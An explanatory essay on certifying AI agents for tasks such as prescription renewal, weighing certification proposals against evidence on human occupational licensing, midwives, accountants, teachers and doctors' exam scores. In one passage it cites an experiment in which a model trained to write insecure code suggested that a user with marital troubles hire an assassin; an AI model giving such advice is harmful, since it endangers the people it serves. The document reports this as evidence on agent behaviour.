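# Whether certifying AI agents for specific tasks predicts safe performance

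## What a certificate for an AI agent claims

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and permissions that let it act for a user. An ordinary chatbot asked about headphones gives advice, whereas an agent may open a browser, compare products and buy a pair. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents by their ability to act on the world outside the conversation and to work from instructions that leave out many details.

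An AI agent can mistakenly spend money, send messages or change a patient's medicines, so some regulators and companies now certify agents, often for a single task. In certification, a third party, the certifier, tests a candidate and states that it met a standard. Utah lets software renew prescriptions in pilot programmes, and companies can seek a certificate for their agents under a private standard called AIUC-1. People who rely on a certificate want to know whether the agent will behave safely after testing, but the certifier has only a record of how it did on a past date, under conditions the certifier chose. How well that record predicts the agent's future behaviour is an empirical question, and it may predict very little.

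### The whole system, for one task

The underlying model determines only part of what an agent does, so certifying the model once for everyone to build on would be simpler but incomplete. Chan and colleagues count memory and scaffolding (the program that gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands) as parts of the agent. They also distinguish the agent from the agent instance, which is the copy that runs for one user with its own history and tools. Because their histories and tools can differ, two instances of the same model can behave differently.

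Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that developers filter a model's output and attach hidden instructions to what the user types. Further training can also change behaviour far outside what it targets. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

The same reasoning applies to the task. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that use a person's own accounts, argues that permission to compare products or summarise messages should not extend to paying for the products or sending messages. A certificate therefore covers the task only with the users, tools, permissions and conditions that the certifier considered. An agent that gains a payment tool after its test would, strictly speaking, need to be certified again.

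### Registration, certification and licensing

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, distinguished three degrees of control over who may do a kind of work. Under registration, practitioners must put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot refuse anyone who signs. Friedman gives the example of a taxi passenger who is robbed at night and can identify the driver by remembering the number in the cab. Under certification, an agency attests that a person has certain skills but cannot stop anyone else from working. In most American states at the time, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who passed a particular test could put "CPA" after their names. Under licensing, people without a licence may not practise, and they face a fine or jail if they do.

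Friedman thought certification met nearly every good-faith argument for licensing. It gives customers information about practitioners they cannot judge themselves, and he thought they should still be free to choose someone uncertified. The one decent argument he saw for going further was harm to third parties, such as an epidemic set off by an incompetent physician. That exception may matter more for agents than for barbers, since an agent constantly deals with people who never chose it.

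AI agents have counterparts to all three. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) surveys the registration proposals, including the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's tiered regime modelled on corporate law. The paper also describes the European Union's register of high-risk AI systems, which records that a system exists and who provides it but does not link the system's conduct to that record. Such a register helps an injured person find someone to hold responsible, but it contains no information about how well the agent works.

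The labels are unreliable, though. Raymond notes that state law often requires schoolteachers to be "certified", and that most states require architects to pass a "registration" examination. Both are licences in Friedman's sense. It is safer to classify a credential by what a person without it is barred from doing than by its name.

### Why a certificate might help, and who sets the bar

The standard economic case for certificates comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses the example of used cars. Sellers know whether their car is any good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which a buyer values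 at 0.75*p*. That is always below the price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof lists institutions that arise to counter buyers' uncertainty about quality: guarantees, brand names, and licences and diplomas that show a person meets a known standard. Buyers of AI agents are in much the same position as buyers of used cars, because they have seen a demonstration but not the failures the vendor saw in private.

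A certificate helps buyers only if it separates good from bad, and one that doesn't can leave them worse off than no certificate. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. They cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The seal was presumably worth most to the sites with the most to hide.

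Another problem is how high to set the standard. Leland's 1979 paper, which builds on Akerlof, found that a minimum quality standard raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is not generally the ideal remedy. If a profession sets its own standard, however, it will probably set it too high. The likely reason is that established practitioners gain from scarcity, while the losses fall on customers who can no longer afford the service. Friedman describes a lawyers' meeting where one speaker mocked strict entry rules by comparing them to a ban on every car below a Cadillac, and an audience member defended the rules by saying the country could afford nothing but Cadillac lawyers.

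This pressure could raise or lower standards for AI. Doctors might want a standard that no software can meet, and a large developer might welcome a test too expensive for its smaller rivals. But a developer awaiting approval for its own product wants a low standard. Leland's result assumes that whoever sets the standard profits from keeping others out, but a certifier that depends on vendors' fees may profit from approving their products.

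In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger accepted that "lemons" markets are common but denied that their existence alone justifies a minimum standard. Leland's result that quality will generally be under-supplied does not hold under different assumptions about suppliers' costs.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about certificates often slide between three questions:

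- Does the test score carry information about later performance?
- Does requiring the certificate raise the average quality of what people get?
- Is the gain worth the cost?

These questions can have different answers. An examination might rank doctors perfectly, but a law requiring it could still do nothing for patients if hospitals were already turning weak candidates away. The law could even do harm if it cut the number of doctors so far that patients went to people with no training, as Friedman suspected. A licence can also raise quality when exam scores don't predict performance at all, because doctors have to complete the training or because they fear losing the licence. And a gain in quality may not be worth the price, as with the Cadillacs.

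This distinction matters when using evidence about people. Studies of hiring tests mostly address the first question and studies of licensing laws the second, so a disappointing result about licensing does not show that the exams were uninformative.

### False passes and the base rate

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the testing field, describes licensing and certification as giving the public evidence that certain professional standards have been met. This is a weaker claim than a forecast of performance. To make a forecast, someone has to compare test results with an outcome measure, the later result that the test should predict. For an agent that renews prescriptions, the outcome measure might be harmful renewals per thousand. Predictive validity is how well the test results predict that measure. It is often given as a correlation, where 0 means the test is no help in predicting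 the outcome and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

In the simplest version, each agent either passes or fails and is either safe or unsafe, where "safe" means that its rate of harm in use stays under an agreed limit. The numbers below are invented and are based on 1,000 agents and a test that passes 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones.

| | Safe in use | Unsafe in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
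| Passes the test | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Fails the test | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all candidates who would perform acceptably if nobody screened them, in this case 80%. The 60 agents that pass and turn out unsafe are false passes. Picking a certified agent instead of a random candidate lowers the chance of getting an unsafe one from 20% to about 8% (60 out of 780). The test is therefore useful, though it also rejects 80 agents that would have performed acceptably.

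The same test gives different results when the mix of candidates changes. If only 20% of them are safe, 180 safe agents and 240 unsafe ones pass, so 57% of certified agents are unsafe. If 98% are safe, fewer than 1% of certified agents are unsafe, but only 2% of candidates were unsafe before the test, and 98 of the 112 agents that fail are false alarms. The correlation also changes, from 0.58 in the table to 0.49 when 20% of candidates are safe and 0.27 when 98% are. A buyer therefore can't judge how far to trust a certified agent from the correlation alone, or from a claim such as "our test catches 70% of unsafe agents". The buyer also needs the base rate, which probably nobody knows for a new kind of agent.

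The table would be harder to fill in with real data for two reasons. First, if agents that fail never go into use, nobody finds out how many of the 220 would have been safe. Second, software can be copied. A falsely passed surgeon harms only their own patients, but a company can run thousands of copies of a falsely passed agent. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent make correlated mistakes, which do not average out.

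### Who wants to certify agents, and why

Hadfield and Koh argue that users cannot be sure what a general-purpose agent is optimising for, and that ordinary contracts control it poorly. They suggest that a "digital analog of occupational licensing" may be necessary, which would require agents to have specialised training before working in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure. They also suggest confining agents to approved platforms where someone can monitor them. Their proposal is a sketch, and they leave open whether public or private bodies should run the scheme and how the rules should change as agents improve. The scheme relies at least as much on how developers build an agent as on how it scores, so its success would depend on the training requirement as well as on how well scores predict performance.

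The most detailed proposal comes from medicine. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, observe that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow and well-defined tasks. A generative model that can turn its hand to almost anything strains those rules. Their alternative is to license clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary from the health-policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, sets out the stages:

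- The system passes technical tests for defined competencies, the counterpart of national board examinations.
- It works under supervision in an accredited health centre, as a sort of residency.
- The licence then fixes its scope: which functions, for which patients, with how much autonomy.
- Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its own premises, and can withdraw them.
- The developer reruns updated tests every year and reports clinical results to a board.
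- The board can put a system on probation, demand fixes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of disciplined models.

Liability depends on how autonomous the system is. The supervising clinician and the institution are liable for a system with a restricted licence or a high-risk function, and the developer is liable for one that works more independently.

For prediction, the examination is probably the least interesting part of this proposal. The supervised period and the yearly clinical reports would show whether the examination had predicted anything. In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment". They doubt that the question of who pays for errors is settled and are unsure whether boards could acquire the expertise to judge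 software.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel went further in April 2026, proposing a federal licence. Bergman described to Penn LDI how it would work for an agent giving primary care in a rural clinic. The agent would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. It would get a licence only after this stage. The licence would last a year or two and might allow the agent to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe alone. Bergman objects that federal review of AI happens at the level of the model, while the clinical risk arises where someone deploys it.

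ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US state legislatures, would recognise autonomous clinical AI as a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's draft *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license clinical AI by role and by the seriousness of the condition, and it forbids using the rules to protect the incomes of human practitioners. Support for the principle does not always extend to the practice, and Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, urges wariness about the state's experiment.

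Chan and colleagues propose a more modest role for certificates, as infrastructure like the certificates that let a browser confirm who owns a website. Before dealing with an agent, a business or another agent could look up which tools it can use, how much autonomy its user has authorised and how it handles sensitive data. The system would need ways to issue, check and revoke certificates, and to confirm that a certificate belongs to the agent presenting it.

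Most of these are claims about what the agent is or has permission to do, such as "This agent cannot make payments," and a competent inspector could check many of them today. "This agent will renew prescriptions safely" is a forecast, and it needs the kind of evidence in the table above. Chan and colleagues say certifiers should state only what they can feasibly know given current science, and they doubt that anyone can yet put a useful bound on the chance that an agent will *ever* break a safety constraint.

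## Whether licensing has raised the quality of human work

Decades of results exist for licensed people, but not for certified AI agents. American states have licensed different occupations at different times and on different terms, and economists have used those differences to test whether requiring a license improves the service.

Studies have mostly found little improvement. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a review of nineteen studies, conducted by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Three of the studies found that licensing was good for consumers, four found that it was bad, and the other twelve were unclear, mixed or neutral.

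A count like this isn't very informative, because some of the studies were unlikely to find an improvement even if there was one. Many of the modern studies compare a strict licence with a less strict one. Everyone in their data already holds a licence, so they measure the effect of stricter requirements rather than the effect of having licensing at all.

### Dentists, accountants and teachers

Kleiner and Kudrle's *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* found that stricter licensing of dentists raised prices but had no effect on dental health. It used data on the teeth of people joining the US Air Force, who come from all over the country, to compare recruits who had lived in strict states with those from more relaxed ones. According to *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), NBER's summary of the working paper, the strictest states passed fewer than 80%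 of candidates on the dental exam and restricted entry by dentists licensed elsewhere. The most relaxed states passed more than 90% and had an arrangement for accepting dentists from other states.

This comparison is fairly crude. Recruits are young, and their teeth depend on diet and fluoride as well as on dentists. Higher prices may also have kept some families away from the dentist, and the harm from less treatment could have offset the benefit of better treatment.

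*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) used a cleaner experiment. An American accountant who wants to audit public companies needs a CPA licence, which used to take 120 semester hours of college, or about four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and the other states followed over the next three decades. Because they switched at different times, Barrios could compare the change in a state that had just adopted the rule with the change over the same years in states that hadn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

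The number of people taking the CPA exam for the first time fell by about 15%. Both strong and weak candidates stayed away, so the drop did not raise quality by removing only the weak ones. The number who passed all four parts in one sitting fell by 10% and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Barrios then collected the LinkedIn profiles of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states. Those who qualified under the 150-hour rule were not promoted faster, did not make partner sooner and did not stay longer at their firms. Supporters of the rule had also promised better communication skills, so Barrios compared the job descriptions that the CPAs wrote on their profiles. The descriptions by those who qualified under the rule were slightly shorter and equally complex.

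Promotion measures only indirectly whether an auditor catches errors, although Barrios shows that promotion and tenure correlate with audit outcomes at state level. Barrios designed the sample to detect changes of 10–25%, so the study could have missed a smaller gain. But accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster in the same data, so the measure does detect some differences between accountants. At least half the states are now creating routes to the licence that require less education, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*.

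For schoolteachers, the answer depends on whether one looks at the average teacher or the weakest. Angrist and Guryan, in papers from 2004 and 2008, studied state laws that required new teachers to pass a basic-skills or subject exam. They used data from four years between 1987 and 1999 and measured teacher quality by the selectivity of the teacher's college. The exams had no significant effect on average quality.

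Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, used the same measure but also examined the top and bottom of the profession. They point out that a stricter rule can deter both weak candidates who would struggle to meet it and strong candidates who have better-paid options. Average quality might then stay the same even though quality at the top and bottom changes.

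One study coded 37 teacher licensing requirements in each state from 1991 to 2007, combined them into an index of strictness, and matched it to survey data on 26,280 teachers. When strictness rose by one standard deviation, quality at the 10th percentile of secondary school teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations. In the main analysis, quality did not change significantly at the average or the 90th percentile, and elementary school teachers showed no detectable change anywhere in the distribution.

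The bottom of the distribution probably matters most for safety, and a study of averages can miss it. But the measure of teacher quality here is weak. It is the average SAT score (the US college admissions test) of new students at the college the teacher attended, which is fixed before the teacher has taught a lesson. Larsen and colleagues cite evidence both for and against the idea that academically stronger teachers get better results from their pupils.

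Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) compared the results of New York City pupils whose teachers held a standard certificate with those of pupils whose teachers had come in by an alternative route. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, lists their finding as "no effect" in a table of earlier research. The state had allowed both groups of teachers to work, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of the standard route than about what would happen if schools could hire anyone.

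### Home repairs and haircuts

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) analysed transactions on a large online platform for hiring home-improvement professionals. The platform verified licences, but reviews affected customers' choices more than licence status did. The researchers found some evidence that customers treated reviews and licences as substitutes. States with stricter licensing requirements had less competition and higher prices, and customers there were no more satisfied.

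Customer satisfaction reflects what customers can see, such as whether the painter arrived on time and left the floor clean. It is a poor guide to whether wiring is safe, since a fault behind the wall may take years to show.

The same problem affects the Institute for Justice's own study, which used ratings from Yelp, a site where customers give businesses up to five stars. The study compared businesses in nine pairs of neighbouring states, using only those close to the shared border, where local conditions should be similar. For interior designers, locksmiths, manicurists and tree trimmers, one state in each pair required a licence and the other did not. Barbers and cosmetologists need a licence everywhere, so for them the study compared a heavier requirement with a lighter one.

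In seven of the nine pairs, the Institute for Justice found no statistically significant difference. In the other two, cosmetologists scored higher in the state with lighter rules. Those in New York scored 0.34 stars higher than those in Connecticut and 0.28 stars higher than those in New Jersey. The institute concludes that the benefits of licensing are overstated and urges lawmakers to reject or repeal any licence that isn't necessary to protect the public.

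That much confidence isn't quite justified. The average gap across all nine pairs, ignoring direction, was about 0.27 stars, so the seven "insignificant" gaps must have averaged about 0.26, nearly as large as the significant New Jersey gap. For most of these pairs, the data were evidently too limited to rule out a difference of a quarter of a star in either direction. Even a precise rating of a tree trimmer would probably miss rare accidents, such as a branch going through a roof.

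### Midwives before 1940

The best evidence that licensing can save lives is about a century old. In 1900, American women usually gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife, and only eight states required midwives to have a licence. Over the next four decades, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births.

In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues collected death records for 1900–1940, when 22 states introduced licensing for midwives. They had figures from before and after the law for 18 states. Using the same basic method as Barrios, they found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or roughly 43 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If the laws did not change that share, and the whole reduction came from births that midwives attended, deaths among their patients fell by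 about 18%.

The obvious worry is that states passed these laws at a time when childbirth was getting safer anyway. Anderson and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in the states that were about to pass a law.
- Deaths from tetanus, and from sepsis unconnected with childbirth, did not fall when the laws came in. They should have if doctors and the public were simply getting better at hygiene.
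- The laws had no visible connection with the move to hospital births, which the researchers tracked by counting hospital bassinets.
- The fall was about 9% in states with larger black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives, and there was no sign of one elsewhere.
- The effect was also stronger in towns, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly.

City records also show a fall, but its size is less certain. The estimate is 19–22%, which shrinks to 6.7% once the analysis allows each city to have its own long-run trend. The results for infant deaths are weaker. State figures suggest a fall of under 3%, and city figures show no overall change. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe every public health measure that states took in those years. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of strict and relaxed states at one point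 in time.

The states required little of midwives seeking a licence. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get one after basic instruction from a public health nurse or a county health officer. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult cases. An official in South Carolina wrote that the teaching was mostly about "what not to do" and simple rules of cleanliness.

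Even the least demanding midwifery licences reduced deaths by about 5%. States that required an exam did no better. States that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school may have done better, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

A few other studies report gains, though on thinner evidence. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2005 paper in which Law and Kim found fewer deaths from appendicitis in states with stricter physician licensing. Appendicitis occurs more or less at random, so deaths from it are a reasonable measure of physician quality, but Law and Kim had data for only three years, each a decade apart. Hotz and Xiao (2011) found that state regulation of child care raised its quality. The regulation also reduced the number of providers, particularly in poor areas, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers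 and Workers?* notes.

### Why a tougher rule often changes so little

A common complaint is that licences count hours instead of skill. The accountants' rule fits this complaint well. Candidates could fill the extra 30 hours with a master's degree, a second major or individual courses outside any degree, without having to take any more accounting than before. In Oklahoma, a bill that would have required graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it. Legislators passed the requirement only after it was changed to accept any higher-level courses.

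Passing a licensing exam does not necessarily show that someone can do the work. The Center for Growth and Opportunity describes a 1980 study by Maurizi of the written test for building contractors in California. Half of the exam had not changed in 11 years, so some applicants passed by studying old questions without learning how to do the work.

The evidence from teachers and midwives doesn't favour exams over required hours of study either. In Larsen and colleagues' data, the requirements that raised the bottom of the distribution were mainly academic courses, and teacher tests had no robust effect. The midwives' exams had no visible benefit beyond that of a nurse's basic instruction. A requirement seems to help when it covers something the outcome depends on, whether or not it ends in a test. The 30 hours required of accountants could be in any subject, so they were unlikely to help.

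Another explanation is that licensing drives good people away along with bad ones. The evidence on accountants also fits this explanation, since the rule cost strong candidates a year's pay. The evidence on teachers is weaker, because the change at the top of the distribution was negative but not significant. Census figures for midwives show no shortage after licensing and perhaps a small increase. But untrained women who helped at births rarely called themselves midwives, so nobody knows how the total supply of help changed.

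Reviews may explain why licences add so little on a home-services platform, where customers can read about a painter's last fifty jobs. Reviews can't explain the result for dentists, because Kleiner and Kudrle's data come from before people could look up a dentist's ratings online. Accountants don't depend much on public reviews, but their employers interview them and watch them work, and may be able to judge their quality that way.

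The most serious problem for safety is that many of the outcome measures could not have detected rare harm. Licensing midwives, for example, prevented about 43 deaths per 100,000 births. Even if all of those deaths would have been among the 40% of births that midwives attended, that is one death prevented in about 900 births. The busiest licensed midwives attended around 50 births a year, so each would have prevented about one death every 18 years. No family could have noticed the difference, and star ratings would not have shown it.

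It also matters whether the rule could have much effect on the outcome being measured. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kleiner and co-authors, who found that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled medicines made no difference to infant mortality. The rule probably could not have made much difference, since very few infant deaths can depend on a nurse's prescription for a controlled drug.

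The accountancy study's null result is fairly good evidence that 30 extra hours of unspecified college coursework did not transform the profession, but the Yelp study's is poor evidence about licensing in dangerous work.

### What was different about the midwives

Before the licensing laws, anyone in most states could work as a midwife. Anderson and colleagues think this is why they found an effect when most earlier researchers, who studied the tightening or loosening of existing rules, did not. Licensing can exclude more unqualified workers when fewer workers are competent to begin with.

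Childbirth also had a known and common danger in puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry to the mother on their hands. The fever caused 38% of the maternal deaths in the data, and cleanliness did a lot to prevent it. After licensing, deaths from the fever fell by about 8% and deaths from other causes fell by about 7%, so better hygiene can't explain the whole decline. The researchers suggest that licensed midwives could at least recognise complications and call a doctor in time.

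Finally, the outcome was easy to trace because a single attendant was responsible for each birth and the government counted the deaths. In a modern hospital, a patient depends on several specialists, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of licensing any one of them.

Kiser offers a modern contrast, using American birth records from 1989 to 2021. When states began to license midwives who are not nurses, home births rose by 20–30%, but Kiser found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or infants. Because these laws widened the choice of attendant, and mattered most for college-educated mothers and low-risk pregnancies, they were unlikely to repeat the gains of 1920.

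All of these differences probably helped, but a single clear success cannot show how much each contributed. The midwives' result does not predict a similar gain from introducing a harder exam in a profession that already has one.

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent that renews prescriptions is in some ways closer to a midwife in 1900 than to a modern dentist, because few places have an established licence for its work. A first licensing requirement might therefore catch failures that tightening an existing one would not, but only if there are bad agents that hospitals don't already reject.

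The midwives' rules also have a fairly direct counterpart for AI agents. Several states banned licensed midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and some required them to call a doctor when labour went wrong. A developer can remove an agent's permission to take dangerous actions, and a certifier can check that the permission is gone and test whether the agent hands difficult cases to a human. The evidence from midwives gives some reason to put effort into those checks as well as into a long exam on medical knowledge.

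The 7–8% benefit that Anderson and colleagues measured does not indicate how much a test alone would achieve for AI agents, because it combines the effects of training, selection and supervision. Licensing changed the midwives as well as selecting them, since women who attended the nurse's classes learned to keep their hands clean. An agent learns nothing from taking a test. Its developer may improve it in order to pass, but this could be a real gain or could amount to what the California contractors did with the old questions.

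Shortages should matter less for software. A developer pays for a test once and can then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every new accountant has to complete the extra year. But the copies all share the same faults, a problem that the studies of human licensing don't address.

Checks after entry may matter more than studies of human licensing suggest, since most of those studies examine only entry requirements. Larsen and colleagues cite work by Kraft and co-authors on states that introduced high-stakes evaluation of working teachers. The quality of the weakest new teachers in those states rose, again measured by the colleges they had attended. Presumably some people who expected to do badly chose another career. A developer that expects a regulator to review its agent's results might likewise hold back a weak product, although nobody has tested this.

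Any certification scheme also needs something to compare its results with. Anderson and colleagues could measure the effect of licensing only because the government had counted deaths in childbirth before the licensing laws took effect, and in states that never passed them. If a regulator collects reports of harm only from certified agents, and only once certification begins, it won't be able to tell whether certification made a difference.

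## Which human tests predict later performance, and how strongly

Studies of licensing rules mostly compare whole states, so they can't show whether people with higher exam scores later did better work. Other studies follow individuals, comparing the test scores of doctors, drivers or job applicants with later patient deaths, complaints, crashes or job ratings. The scores usually predict these outcomes to some degree, even where requiring the test seems to achieve little. But they probably predict them less well than most people who rely on a certificate would guess.

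### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

The validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and a measure of performance. Suppose that half of all candidates are good enough at a job, and that a test passes the half with the highest scores. If scores are unrelated to performance, 50% of those who pass will be good enough. That share rises to about 63% with a correlation of 0.4 and about 80% with a correlation of 0.8.

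These figures assume that scores and performance follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution). The share of passing candidates who are good enough is then 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. For *r* = 0.4, the arcsine is 0.412 radians, and dividing by π gives the extra 13 percentage points.

In this example, a test with a correlation of 0.4, which is respectable for a test of people, still gives 37 false passes in every 100 passes. Reducing the scores to a pass or a fail also loses information, so the correlation between *passing* and being good enough is only 0.26. The invented test for AI agents had a pass-fail correlation of 0.58, which makes it much better than most real tests of people.

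### Range restriction and the hiring tests

Researchers can usually measure performance only for people who passed, because the others never did the job. Their scores span a narrower range than those of all applicants, which makes the test look like a weaker predictor than it is, an effect called range restriction. In the example above, the correlation would fall from 0.4 to about 0.25 if researchers saw only the half that passed. A standard formula can correct for this, but only if researchers know how much narrower the range became.

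Earlier reviews of hiring research seem to have routinely made this correction too large, as Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. Many of the underlying studies are "concurrent", which means that an employer tests current employees and compares their scores with their current performance. Nobody was hired or rejected on the basis of that test, so the employees' scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores would. If such a study correctly finds a correlation of 0.25, the correction from the example above would wrongly raise it to 0.4.

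The table compares the revised estimates with those in a well-known 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules. For a work sample, applicants do part of the job.

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
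| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The work sample matters most here because it is the closest human counterpart to giving an AI agent a trial run of its task. Under the assumptions of the example above, the revision lowers the share of passing candidates who are good enough from 68% to 61%, though part of this drop comes from a newer set of studies rather than from the correction. One possible reason work samples don't predict performance better is that they measure what people can do when someone is watching, while job performance also depends on what they do day to day.

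Sackett and colleagues still conclude that hiring tests are useful. Their revision suggests that structured interviews, rather than cognitive ability tests, may be the strongest predictor, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. There is a reasonable case for some correction, because an employer may have hired its current workers on something closely related to the test, such as grades, and since fired the worst of them. The true figures could therefore be somewhat higher than the revised figures, but the difference is hard to estimate without data on the applicants who weren't hired.

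*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a 2023 follow-up by Sackett's team, responds to early reactions and urges readers to consider how much the estimates vary as well as their average. Structured interviews average 0.42, but a particular interview may predict performance better or worse than that. Someone who designs a new test therefore has to check how well that test predicts performance rather than rely on the average for its type.

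Most of this research uses supervisors' ratings to measure performance. The evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt that these ratings are an adequate measure of safety, though they may be fine for choosing a sales assistant.

### Doctors' exams and their patients

The largest recent study of this kind is *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024). It followed 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who care for hospital inpatients, after they finished training between 2016 and 2018. The researchers matched them to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics and the doctors' years of experience.

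The two predictors were each doctor's score on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam and the "milestone" ratings that supervisors give at the end of training. The ratings cover skills from medical knowledge to professionalism.

Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted to hospital within seven days. Over 30 days, they were 3.5% less likely to die, but exam scores were not associated with readmissions.

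The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days, but the confidence interval runs from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely. The ratings may therefore carry a little information, although a link as strong as the exam's looks unlikely. Even the supervisors' rating of medical knowledge, which the exam is supposed to measure, had no visible link with outcomes. The researchers still think the ratings can help training programmes monitor their trainees (Medical Xpress, 2024).

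About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the 8% relative difference between the top and bottom quarters of exam scores amounts to only about one death in 360 stays. The average doctor in the study had 66 of these stays, so, as with the midwives, the difference is too small to see in a single practitioner's record.

ABIM, the certifier, described the result more confidently in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), saying that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes. ABIM also employs the study's lead author, so an independent replication would be useful. A later study by the same group examined ABIM's newer continuous assessment, in which doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months. ABIM (2025) reports that this study again found 8% lower seven-day mortality for the top-scoring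 quarter of doctors. But the patients were treated in the two years before the assessment, so the study links scores to past outcomes and doesn't test whether they predict later ones.

Studies of licensing exams found a similar relationship. In 2014, Norcini and co-authors linked higher licensing scores to fewer deaths among the patients of doctors who had trained abroad. They later did a larger study of Pennsylvania hospital stays for five common conditions, including pneumonia and stroke. USMLE (2023), the programme that runs the exam, reported that higher scores were associated with shorter stays and lower mortality.

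*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Pennsylvania data, covering 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. It found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 6% lower odds of dying in hospital, with an interval of 1% to 11%. This isn't independent confirmation, because the patients come from the same records and the researchers worked with the National Board of Medical Examiners, which manages the exam's data. The link is about twice as strong as the one Gray and colleagues found for the ABIM exam. Their 8% difference between the top and bottom quarters comes to roughly 3% per standard deviation, because the averages of those quarters are about two and a half standard deviations apart on a bell curve.

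In the reanalysis, only about 5% of the variation in mortality was between doctors and 12% was between hospitals. Most of the rest came from the patients and chance, so even a perfect test of doctors could predict little of the variation.

It is fairer to judge the score by how well it predicts the doctor's own contribution to patient survival, and the published estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.15 between the two. By the formula above, a doctor who scored in the top half would have about a 55% chance of also being in the better half for patient survival. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the data leave out doctors who never passed the exam.

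### An exam that predicted complaints

Canada began to require a one-day clinical skills exam in the early 1990s. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints against these doctors, and regulators had upheld 696 after investigation.

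The exam had 20 cases, in which the doctor examined a person trained to play a patient. Examiners scored how well the doctor gathered information, solved the problem and communicated. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, country of training and province, their rate was 52% higher. The other two scores were not related to complaints.

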